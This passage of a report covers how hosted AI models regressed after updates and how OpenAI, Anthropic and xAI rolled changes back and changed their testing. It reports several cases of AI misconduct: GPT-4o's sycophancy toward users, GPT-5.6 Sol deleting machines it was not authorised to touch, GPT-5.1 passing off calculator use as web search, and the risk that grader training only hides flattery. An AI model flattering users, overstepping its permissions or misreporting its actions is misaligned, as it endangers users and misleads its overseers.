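In tests on nine small models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only the model's words cost $67 and reached 0.88. The team then monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's records confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. All the services were cheap, so the results may not carry over to the most expensive models. The method also fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first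 token.

These tests show that something has changed, but not whether it has got worse. A new chip or a harmless software update can trigger them. The 2025 paper recommends using them as a cheap first alarm and running a fuller evaluation whenever one goes off. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and treat them differently, although users would be angry if they found out.

Even a perfect test of this kind could easily have missed the Claude routing fault. A tester who sent one request an hour in early August 2025 would have had an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once on a given day, and one odd reply among 24 would barely have changed the average. A test of the API would not have detected the March 2026 faults, because they were in Claude Code. To catch the deletion bug, an outsider would have had to test Claude Code, including sessions left idle.

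## How providers decided to roll back, and what it took

Once a provider believes an update has made a model worse, it can patch the system prompt, restore the old version, repair the fault or switch the service off. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI patched the system prompt on a Sunday night but did not finish returning users to the old weights until Tuesday.

### What each option costs

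A prompt patch is fast, but it only helps with faults that a model can correct by following instructions. Telling a model to be more critical may reduce its sycophancy, but no instruction to Claude could have stopped the sampling software from dropping the most likely token. A new instruction can also do harm, as Anthropic's 25-word limit did.

Restoring the old version works even if nobody knows what caused the fault, as long as engineers know which update to remove. Users lose everything else in the update, including any improvements. The old version also has to work with surrounding software that may have changed since that version was last used.

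A repair keeps an update's improvements, but users have to live with the fault until engineers understand it and the repair reaches every server. InfoQ pointed out that Anthropic has to validate any infrastructure change on all its hardware platforms and configurations. That applies to repairs too, and may partly explain why the correction to Claude's routing took two weeks to reach all of Amazon Bedrock.

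Switching the service off stops the harm immediately and needs no diagnosis, but it also takes away all the good answers. xAI could do this to Grok's account on X because the account was only one way of using the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and most of them were presumably not asking for advice that flattery makes dangerous.

### The GPT-4o reversal, day by day

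OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday, April 25. Users complained about the flattery right away. For the next two days, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Some of those figures may well have looked good, because users in the A/B test had liked this version, HH, and a larger group would probably have reacted similarly.

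By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous weights.

Also on Monday, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, remembered thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." According to the two reporters, OpenAI had decided the day before to withdraw HH, so it did not wait to learn why HH flattered people. To repair HH instead, it would have had to find the cause, retrain the model and test the result while HH stayed in service.

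The rollback took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman announced that all free users had received the older version overnight and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI said it had gone slowly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

It gave no technical details, but a sudden switch would be difficult for any service of this size, since a server cannot answer users while it loads different weights. If a provider can spare 5% of its servers at a time, and each group takes an hour to reload and check, the whole changeover takes 20 hours. (Both figures are invented.)

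### The rollback that broke ChatGPT

OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because a rollback ten months earlier had triggered a much wider failure. On June 17, 2024, its engineers began a rollback because of a problem in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. For about two and a half hours, ChatGPT returned far more errors than usual, and at one point most requests failed.

OpenAI (2024) traced the failure to a slowdown in its "schema service", which supplies the format for the event records that parts of ChatGPT send each other. A recent infrastructure change, combined with the rollback, had produced an abnormally large number of requests to this service. The outside library that made the requests held up the whole process until each reply arrived, so ChatGPT's processes stalled and users' requests timed out. The failure was unrelated to the inference problem that the engineers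 were trying to undo.

OpenAI's engineers resolved the timeouts by rolling forward, which means deploying newer software instead of returning to an older version. ChatGPT's responses then counted as successful in the system but were usually empty. OpenAI attributed the empty responses to another regression, caused by recent code changes. Engineers fixed it and rolled forward a second time.

An old version is only safe to restore if the systems around it still match the ones it was built for. Other teams keep changing those systems after the version leaves service, so the risk tends to grow with its age. OpenAI's list of remedies included removing the code that stalled, making test conditions more like the live service, adding an alarm for unusually short responses, and making rollbacks faster.

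### Why OpenAI restored the March version

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back one version, to the late March release called GG, even though Altman's complaint about flattery had also applied to that version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because the company did not want to lose its gains in math, science and coding.

According to OpenAI's release notes, the March 27 update was supposed to write simpler code for web pages, produce programs that ran more consistently, and follow complicated instructions more closely. The previous version, from January 29, had already improved on several math and science tests, so if OpenAI had gone back to it, users would have lost only the progress made since then. The notes give no scores for the March update, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of how much GG and the January version flattered people. Outsiders therefore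 cannot judge whether OpenAI made a good trade.

The choice mattered for a long time. The release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default on August 7, 100 days after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not sort the cases by version, and some began before April, so the cases do not show how much harm GG did after its return. They do show that flattery can harm some users far more than a bad answer in math would.

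In its public explanation on May 2, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses." That was true compared with HH, but OpenAI did not mention that its chief executive had found the restored version too flattering.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a different version, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, as the one OpenAI went back to. This is almost certainly wrong. The release notes list updates to GPT-4o on November 20, January 29, March 27 and April 25, so a return to the November version would have undone three updates. The April 29 entry says that OpenAI had reverted "the most recent update," which leaves the March version, the one that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also name.

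The confusion may come from the version names. When OpenAI released the March version, developers could get it only under the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and the company planned to give it a dated name some weeks later. Someone looking for the previous version in a list of dated snapshots might easily have picked the November one.

### Reverting on suspicion

Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the token-dropping bug in Claude Sonnet 4, but the company restored that model's old token-selection code as a precaution. This carried little risk for users because the old code, though slightly less precise, presumably included the workaround that had hidden the bug. Engineers could keep looking for the cause while the old code ran.

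Anthropic's rollbacks that summer were otherwise narrow, reaching some models days after others. It restored the old code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 but not for Claude Opus 3 until September 12, the day it announced that the bug affected that model too. There had been a similar delay in fixing the faulty server configuration that put Thai characters into English answers. The notice Willison copied shows that Anthropic had restored the old inference software for Opus 4.1 by August 28. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until September 2.

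The two rollbacks almost certainly undid the same fault. If so, a broader rollback would have spared Sonnet 4 users five days of corrupted answers. Anthropic has not explained the delay. Its engineers may not yet have known that the models shared a fault, or they may have been reluctant to change a model without strong evidence that it was faulty. Sonnet 4 also had the routing fault at the time, which would have made its symptoms harder to interpret.

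On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in response to an automatic warning. It had released the version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. According to the release notes, monitoring software had detected an increase in content flags, which mark text that may break the company's rules. The notes do not mention user complaints. Flags are easy to count, but there was no comparable measure for flattery.

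xAI had the clearest grounds for acting before it understood the cause, because Grok was posting praise of Hitler in public. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, 2025, and the company disabled the account at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, 16 hours after the faulty update. People could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

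With the account off, xAI had time to diagnose the fault. Engadget reported that the company then removed the old code and restructured the system around it. Users of the X account went without the chatbot for a while, which was a small loss compared with more hours of such posts. xAI could probably have turned the account off sooner, since it didn't need to know which line of the instructions was to blame before doing so.

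### Reasoning effort: 34 days

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change 34 days later, on April 7. It could have reversed it on any day in between by changing one value. Anthropic had no bug to find and only had to decide whether users minded slightly weaker answers more than long waits.

Anthropic first responded to the complaints by making the setting easier to see. It added startup notices and a way to choose the effort level within the program. It also brought back "ultrathink," a keyword for requesting more thought, but most users stayed on medium effort.

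That result was hard to interpret because people tend to keep a default whatever it is. Some may have been happy with medium, but others had probably not read the notices, or did not connect the setting with the mistakes they were seeing. Anthropic changed its mind after more customers told it they would rather start with the smarter setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The 34 days apply only to some customers, since Pro and Max subscribers waited about two weeks longer.

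OpenAI reversed only part of a similar change. On January 10, 2026, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking thought on the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly reduced the Extended setting, which people choose to get more thinking. OpenAI restored Extended 25 days later, on February 4, but kept the deliberate reductions. It had reduced Standard slightly further on February 3.

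OpenAI could keep its faster default more easily because ChatGPT users who wanted depth could choose a separate setting, at least after it was working again. Many Claude Code users were giving the program long programming tasks, where a weak answer can waste more time than it saves.

### Old products that users wanted back

OpenAI reversed two other decisions even though nothing was broken. The first was to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day GPT-5 launched. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff.

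Some people had lost a tool their work depended on, and others missed GPT-4o's personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, August 10, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and he conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on "was a mistake." On August 13, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that all paying users could choose it again.

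This was easier than the April rollback because GPT-5 stayed in service. OpenAI only had to keep some servers running the old model for users who asked for it, rather than move everyone back to it. Interpreting the demand was harder, because GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did, and some people disliked it for that reason. Acting on such complaints may restore something useful, but it may also restore the behavior that led OpenAI to withdraw HH.

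Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice. That May, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

The other reversal concerned GPT-5's router, which chose between fast and slow models. In a release note dated December 11, 2025, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

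The router had done part of what OpenAI wanted. Shortly after launch, Altman said it had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But reasoning models can take minutes to respond. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* recounts that a source told WIRED the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI explained the rollback by saying that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience.

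These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and leave. The Decoder suspected that cost also mattered, because reasoning models are expensive to run. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, which is consistent with that suspicion. A simpler possible explanation is that people who pay for ChatGPT are more willing to wait for a good answer. The claim about daily users rests on one anonymous source, and OpenAI has not published the figures.

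The router had also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, so removing it could have made the service less safe for some people. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks. The company had begun to change where it sent these conversations before December. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle them as well as the reasoning model did, and started sending them to that model instead.

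### How long each reversal took

The table counts the days from each change's release until the provider reversed or repaired it. The dates for most of the 2025 Claude fixes come from Anthropic's postmortem and agree with FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025).

| Change | Released | Reversed or repaired | Days | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
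| ChatGPT gibberish | Feb. 20, 2024 | Feb. 21 | 21 − 20 = 1 | OpenAI's status page |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Apr. 25, 2025 | Apr. 29 | 29 − 25 = 4 | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| Grok and South Africa | May 14, 2025 | May 15 | 15 − 14 = 1 | xAI's statement; press reports |
| o4-mini response length | Less than a week earlier | June 6, 2025 | Under 7 | OpenAI's release notes |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | July 7, 2025 | July 8 (account off) | 16 hours ÷ 24 = 0.7 | Engadget |
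| Claude routing, first fix | Aug. 5, 2025 | Sept. 4 | 26 + 4 = 30 | Anthropic |
| Claude routing, last platform | Aug. 5, 2025 | Sept. 18 | 26 + 18 = 44 | Anthropic; FAUN.dev |
| GPT-5 switcher failure | Aug. 7, 2025 | Aug. 8 at the latest | 1 or less | Altman's post of Aug. 8 |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Aug. 7, 2025 | Aug. 13 | 13 − 7 = 6 | Willison; SiliconANGLE |
| GPT-5 router, free and Go | Aug. 7, 2025 | Dec. 11 | 24 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 11 = 126 | Willison; Gizmodo |
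| Corrupted output, Opus 4.1 | Aug. 25, 2025 | Aug. 28 | 56.5 hours ÷ 24 = 2.4 | Willison |
| Corrupted output, Sonnet 4 | Aug. 25, 2025 | Sept. 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Anthropic |
| Dropped tokens, Haiku 3.5 | Aug. 26, 2025 | Sept. 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Anthropic |
| Dropped tokens, Sonnet 4 (suspected) | Aug. 26, 2025 | Sept. 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Anthropic's status page |
| Dropped tokens, Opus 3 | Aug. 26, 2025 | Sept. 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Anthropic |
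| Codex environment variables | Oct. 1, 2025 | Jan. 9, 2026 | 30 + 30 + 31 + 9 = 100 | johnzfitch's account |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking | Jan. 10, 2026 | Feb. 4 | 21 + 4 = 25 | OpenAI's release notes |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | Mar. 4, 2026 | Apr. 7 | 27 + 7 = 34 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code deleted reasoning | Mar. 26, 2026 | Apr. 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code length limit | Apr. 16, 2026 | Apr. 20 | 20 − 16 = 4 | Anthropic |

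The table has no row for the goblin problem because OpenAI never restored older weights to fix it. The day count for GPT-4o starts when the rollout was complete. Counting from Thursday, when the rollout began, would make it five days.

Sources disagree about when two of the incidents ended. Anthropic's status page lists September 5 as the end of the dropped tokens for both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, a day later than the postmortem's date for Haiku. For the ChatGPT gibberish, OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and had identified the problem seven minutes later. Gizmodo, which read the status page that day, reported that the incident was over at 11:14 the next morning, after about 16 and a half hours. The page now shows a time exactly nine hours earlier, which looks like a time zone conversion error. Gizmodo also found users still complaining in the early morning, so the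 longer duration is more likely.

The technical work of rolling back explains little of the variation in how long providers took. OpenAI needed one day to restore GPT-4o's weights, which was probably the largest job in the table, while changing one setting in Claude Code took 34 days. Providers acted within days when the symptom was obvious and the suspect update was recent. They took weeks when engineers had to find the cause, or when managers had to be persuaded that users wanted the change undone.

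### An illustrative rule for reverting

A simple rule can show why a provider might wait in one case and act without proof in another. It is an illustration and does not describe any company's policy. The provider should revert if:

*p* × *h* × *t* > *C*

A rollback is justified when *p* × *h* × *t* is at least *C*, where *p* is the chance that the update is at fault, *h* is the harm it does per day if it is, *t* is the number of days until a repair would be ready, and *C* is the cost of reverting. The lowest chance that justifies a rollback is therefore *C* / (*h* × *t*).

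Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bug in Sonnet 4's token-selection code would do 10 points of harm a day and take 14 days to repair, while going back to the old code would do 7 points of harm in total. Rolling back would then do less expected harm if the chance of a bug were above 7 / 140, or 5%. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but they had confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 after the same release, so they had reason to put the chance well above 5% and roll back without waiting for proof.

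Rolling back was more disruptive for GPT-4o, because it meant losing a whole update and moving hundreds of millions of people to different weights. If that disruption counts as 70 points, and the harm and repair time stay the same, the threshold for rolling back rises to 50%. On Friday, with a few complaints, the chance that the update was faulty might have been 20%, since some users dislike every update. By Sunday, the evidence might have raised it to 90%. On these numbers, OpenAI was right to wait on Friday and to revert once the evidence was stronger.

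If the harm was as high as 50 points a day, the threshold is only 10%, and OpenAI should have reverted on Friday. The lower figure might suit the average user, who got too many compliments, but the replies that congratulated people for giving up their medication are a reason to use the higher one, even if they were rare.

The rule has to be changed to cover the choice between GG and the January version. Going back to January would have left users without the March improvements every day until a repair was ready, so the loss would have grown with time, just as the harm did. Apart from the one-time trouble of switching, the provider therefore has to compare only the daily harm with the daily loss, however long the repair takes. By keeping GG, OpenAI in effect judged that a day of GG's milder flattery was less bad than a day without the newer model's gains in math, science and coding.

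## What providers changed afterward, and whether it worked

After their faults, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to change how they test updates. Their later system cards, the safety reports that providers publish with new models, help show whether they did so.

### OpenAI's sycophancy tests

In May 2025, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, testers' unease about HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, could have blocked its launch. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

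OpenAI published results of its sycophancy tests with GPT-5 that August. It took conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. It then tested the model offline on a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery. It also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests.

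| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in A/B tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not given |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a poor baseline, the latest GPT-4o, which was almost certainly still the March version that Altman had found too flattering. OpenAI gave no score for the HH update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new test would have stopped it. It also did not explain the scale, so a score of 0.052 may not mean that 5.2% of responses were sycophantic.

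Training on the score makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can learn to satisfy the grader without giving franker advice. If the grader penalizes gushing praise but misses quiet agreement with a bad plan, training may remove only the praise. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term, but warns that it becomes more dangerous once people stop noticing it. The A/B figures do not rule out the possibility that flattery only became subtler, since OpenAI may have used the same grader for them.

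Evidence from outside the company also suggests that GPT-5 flattered people less. Some users wanted GPT-4o back because they missed its validation. In tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was one of the models that did not become significantly more agreeable when given memory.

OpenAI has also published before-and-after tests for at least one routine update. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15, 2025, version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on October 3. The new tests included one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a subject OpenAI was still researching when it launched HH. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

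### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that could probably have revealed HH's flattery before launch. Software takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last response. The candidate model writes a new one. Other models then check the new responses for bad behavior, and engineers use the results to estimate how often such behavior will occur after release.

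An A/B test of HH measured whether users liked its answers. Replaying ordinary conversations would have let OpenAI judge the answers by its own standards without showing them to users. But someone would still have had to instruct the grader to look for flattery, and OpenAI's description of the method does not mention sycophancy.

The company tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Across all the releases studied, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 responses, the estimate might be 15 or about 7. The worst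 errors could be roughly ten times larger.

The replays also exposed a fault that nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release. It was the only new kind of misbehavior the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the evidence that such audits catch unforeseen faults is one successful case, identified in hindsight.

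The method cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also regenerates only one response per conversation, so it does not show what happens when a model flatters someone for hours. OpenAI partly addresses this limitation with another test, in which software plays a troubled user through a long conversation and graders check every reply.

A replay would also have missed most of the faults in other layers. For example, a simulation run in July cannot detect a router misconfiguration introduced in August. OpenAI found that much of its error came from differences between the simulation and the real service, especially when a model uses tools whose results change, such as web search.

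### Known problems that did not block a launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed its employees' coding sessions before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The new model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

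In one case, an employee had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such behavior was still rare. It listed the problem among the most important findings in the system card and advised people to supervise the model on long coding tasks. The tests worked, and OpenAI kept its promise to disclose known limitations. Whether it kept its promise about blocking launches is a matter of judgment, because it had promised only to consider blocking a launch over behavior problems.

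OpenAI launched GPT-5 and promised improvements, even though its fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two tests of prohibited content, one covering threatening hate speech and the other sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity and found that an existing model, o4-mini, did about as badly on the hate speech. The company later brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT and kept it there until February 2026, although it scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model.

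OpenAI may have rejected several models that flatter users since May 2025, which would mean its rule is working well, but the public sees only the launches that went ahead. At least one later release disappointed the company. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* that, a little over three years after ChatGPT's debut, Altman said of its latest version, "I think we just screwed that up."

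OpenAI's promise of early testing by volunteers is harder to assess, since it applied only "in some cases." There is more evidence about its promise of better release notes. Its model release notes have recorded small changes, such as the new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant and the mistaken cut to the Extended thinking setting. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle.

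### Anthropic's 2025 promises and the Claude Code faults

In September 2025, after its three infrastructure bugs, Anthropic promised evaluations that would better distinguish a working model from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on its live systems, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without giving up their privacy. Less than six months later, it made the first of the three changes that damaged Claude Code.

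Tests of the live API would not have reached the harness or its system prompt, so these faults do not show that the continuous evaluations failed. In its account of the faults, Anthropic wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the inference software were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to find faults in those layers. It did not explain how, but continuous testing of the live API would be an obvious way.

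Anthropic's promise of more sensitive evaluations was less successful, since weeks of testing did not reveal the harm from the 25-word limit. The company had apparently improved its tests for broken servers but had not tested its own instructions as carefully. Even with better debugging tools, it took more than a week to diagnose the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

### The rules of April 2026

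Anthropic's next promises covered the harness. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it said it would add more evaluations, gradual rollouts, and "soak periods," in which a change runs for a while before wider release. The table compares the main promises with the faults that prompted them.

| Promise | Fault it addresses | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public build | Deleted reasoning | An experiment hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even on public builds |
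| Broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt | Length limit | Small drops take thousands of tasks to detect |
| Changes meant for one model apply only to that model | Length limit on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Would not have protected Opus 4.7 |
| The AI code reviewer can read related code | Deleted reasoning | Opus 4.6 missed the bug in Anthropic's trial |
| Soak periods and gradual rollouts | Potentially all three | Staff must first recognize that a change is risky |

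The rule on prompt changes is the most convincing, because Anthropic already knows that its broader evaluations can detect this kind of harm. Anthropic also plans to keep removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each does, which could be expensive. If the prompt had 50 instructions, testing the removal of each on three models would take 150 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold seven or eight would look significant by chance. With 3,700 tasks per version, enough to detect a three-point drop, engineers would need more than 550,000 task runs. They would probably have to use fewer tasks and retest only the lines whose removal seemed to have an effect.

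Soak periods would have helped with the length limit, since Anthropic found the harm within four days of release. They are less certain to help with a bug like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic regarded the change that introduced it as an efficiency improvement, and an engineer who expects a change only to save computing may not put it through the slower process. Even with a soak period, the bug could have escaped notice unless someone resumed an idle session.

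In 2025, everyone at OpenAI switched to the same setup of Codex, its coding agent, that customers used. Anthropic promised only that a "larger share" of its staff would use the public build. It has a reason to keep some staff on other versions, because those who try new features early can find faults before customers get them.

### What has gone wrong since

There appears to be no public account of a quality fault since June 2026 as detailed as those for GPT-4o and Claude. The reforms may have prevented serious faults, but providers may instead have detected fewer of them or published less.

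A brief fault in Codex in May 2026 suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to respond. On May 15, Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. He declared them fixed the next day, according to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. OpenAI had taken about six weeks to report on the Codex complaints of autumn 2025, though it was then looking for several small problems rather than two recent bugs.

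The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and a new product, ChatGPT Work, in July brought more complaints. Users reported a confusing new desktop app, usage limits that ran out quickly, and worse results when several AI agents worked together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Sottiaux promised an update the following week that would restore missing features and show usage more clearly. Most of these were product design problems, and only the complaint about agents resembles a regression.

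A possible fault at the end of August fits the definition better. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that since about August 31, GPT-5.6 Sol had been answering complex requests almost instantly and superficially, as if it were skipping its reasoning. The user said that asking it to analyze more carefully often did not help. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed a fault. The symptoms would fit a lower reasoning setting or a switch to another model. Users can measure response times, and saved times for identical prompts from August and September would be much stronger evidence than memory.

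Users complained again in November, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 and replace it with GPT-6.2. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users called the new model inferior and the change "painful." Their reaction resembles the one to the loss of GPT-4o and is not evidence of a bug.

### Weaker answers on purpose

The clearest reversal of the period involved Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. When users asked Fable 5 for help developing advanced AI models, Anthropic deliberately limited the quality of its answers without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it had backed down by June 10, 2026.

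Anthropic apologized but kept the restriction. It began sending the affected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling developers when it did, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic reroutes “Fable 5” dev requests to a worse model, after backlash*.

Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had written in its Claude Code postmortem that it never intentionally degraded its models. It was responding to suspicions that it did so to save computing power, which is a different purpose from a safety restriction. But it made no exception for safety restrictions, and a developer who got a deliberately weak answer had no way to know the reason. Covert limits also make real faults harder to find, because providers rely heavily on users' complaints and engineers have to separate intentional bad answers from those caused by a bug.

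The restrictions also made independent testing harder. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. This happened with every task on the ProgramBench benchmark. If testers had published a score without noticing, they would have attributed another model's results to Fable 5.

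### How far to trust a postmortem

Providers' accounts have become much more informative. OpenAI explained the ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024 in about a hundred words. Its 2026 account of the goblins included measurements of the faulty reward signal. In its two postmortems, Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the faults and that it had made the wrong tradeoff, admissions that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. The postmortems also include details that critics can examine, such as the code that Mike Hearn criticized in 2025.

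However, such accounts often come late. OpenAI published its longer explanation of the flattery seven days after it finished rolling out the update, while Claude Code users waited 50 days from the first harmful change for an explanation. Anthropic then reset every subscriber's usage limits, which gave them some extra use but did not fix the code they had written with the weakened assistant.

A company chooses what to include in a postmortem. OpenAI left out Altman's criticism of the GPT-4o version it restored, and Anthropic's 2026 postmortem didn't explain the mid-February changes. A company can also decide not to write a postmortem, so the number published is a poor guide to how often hosted models get worse.

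OpenAI's forecasts could make its reports easier to check, because anyone can compare a prediction with what happened later. So far this has worked only in part. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation software. It said it would prioritize such checks in future reports. OpenAI has also begun to log corrections. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings, and it recorded the change at the top of the card.

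Outsiders who try to measure a decline often have too little data. AI Scroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* reports that MarginLab's public tracker recorded a fall in GPT-5.4's pass rate in Codex from 58% to 50% between March 6 and March 9, 2026. The published margins of error imply about 50 tasks a day, so the model passed 29 tasks on the first date and 25 on the second. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear between two such days about 40% of the time. The tracker would need about 600 tasks a day to detect an eight-point fall reliably.

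Outsiders also lack the private conversations that OpenAI replays. OpenAI tested how much this matters by repeating its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. With that much error, an independent group could easily miss a 50% rise in a harmful behavior. It might still notice a larger change by replaying the same conversations with the old and new models, if the provider kept both available.
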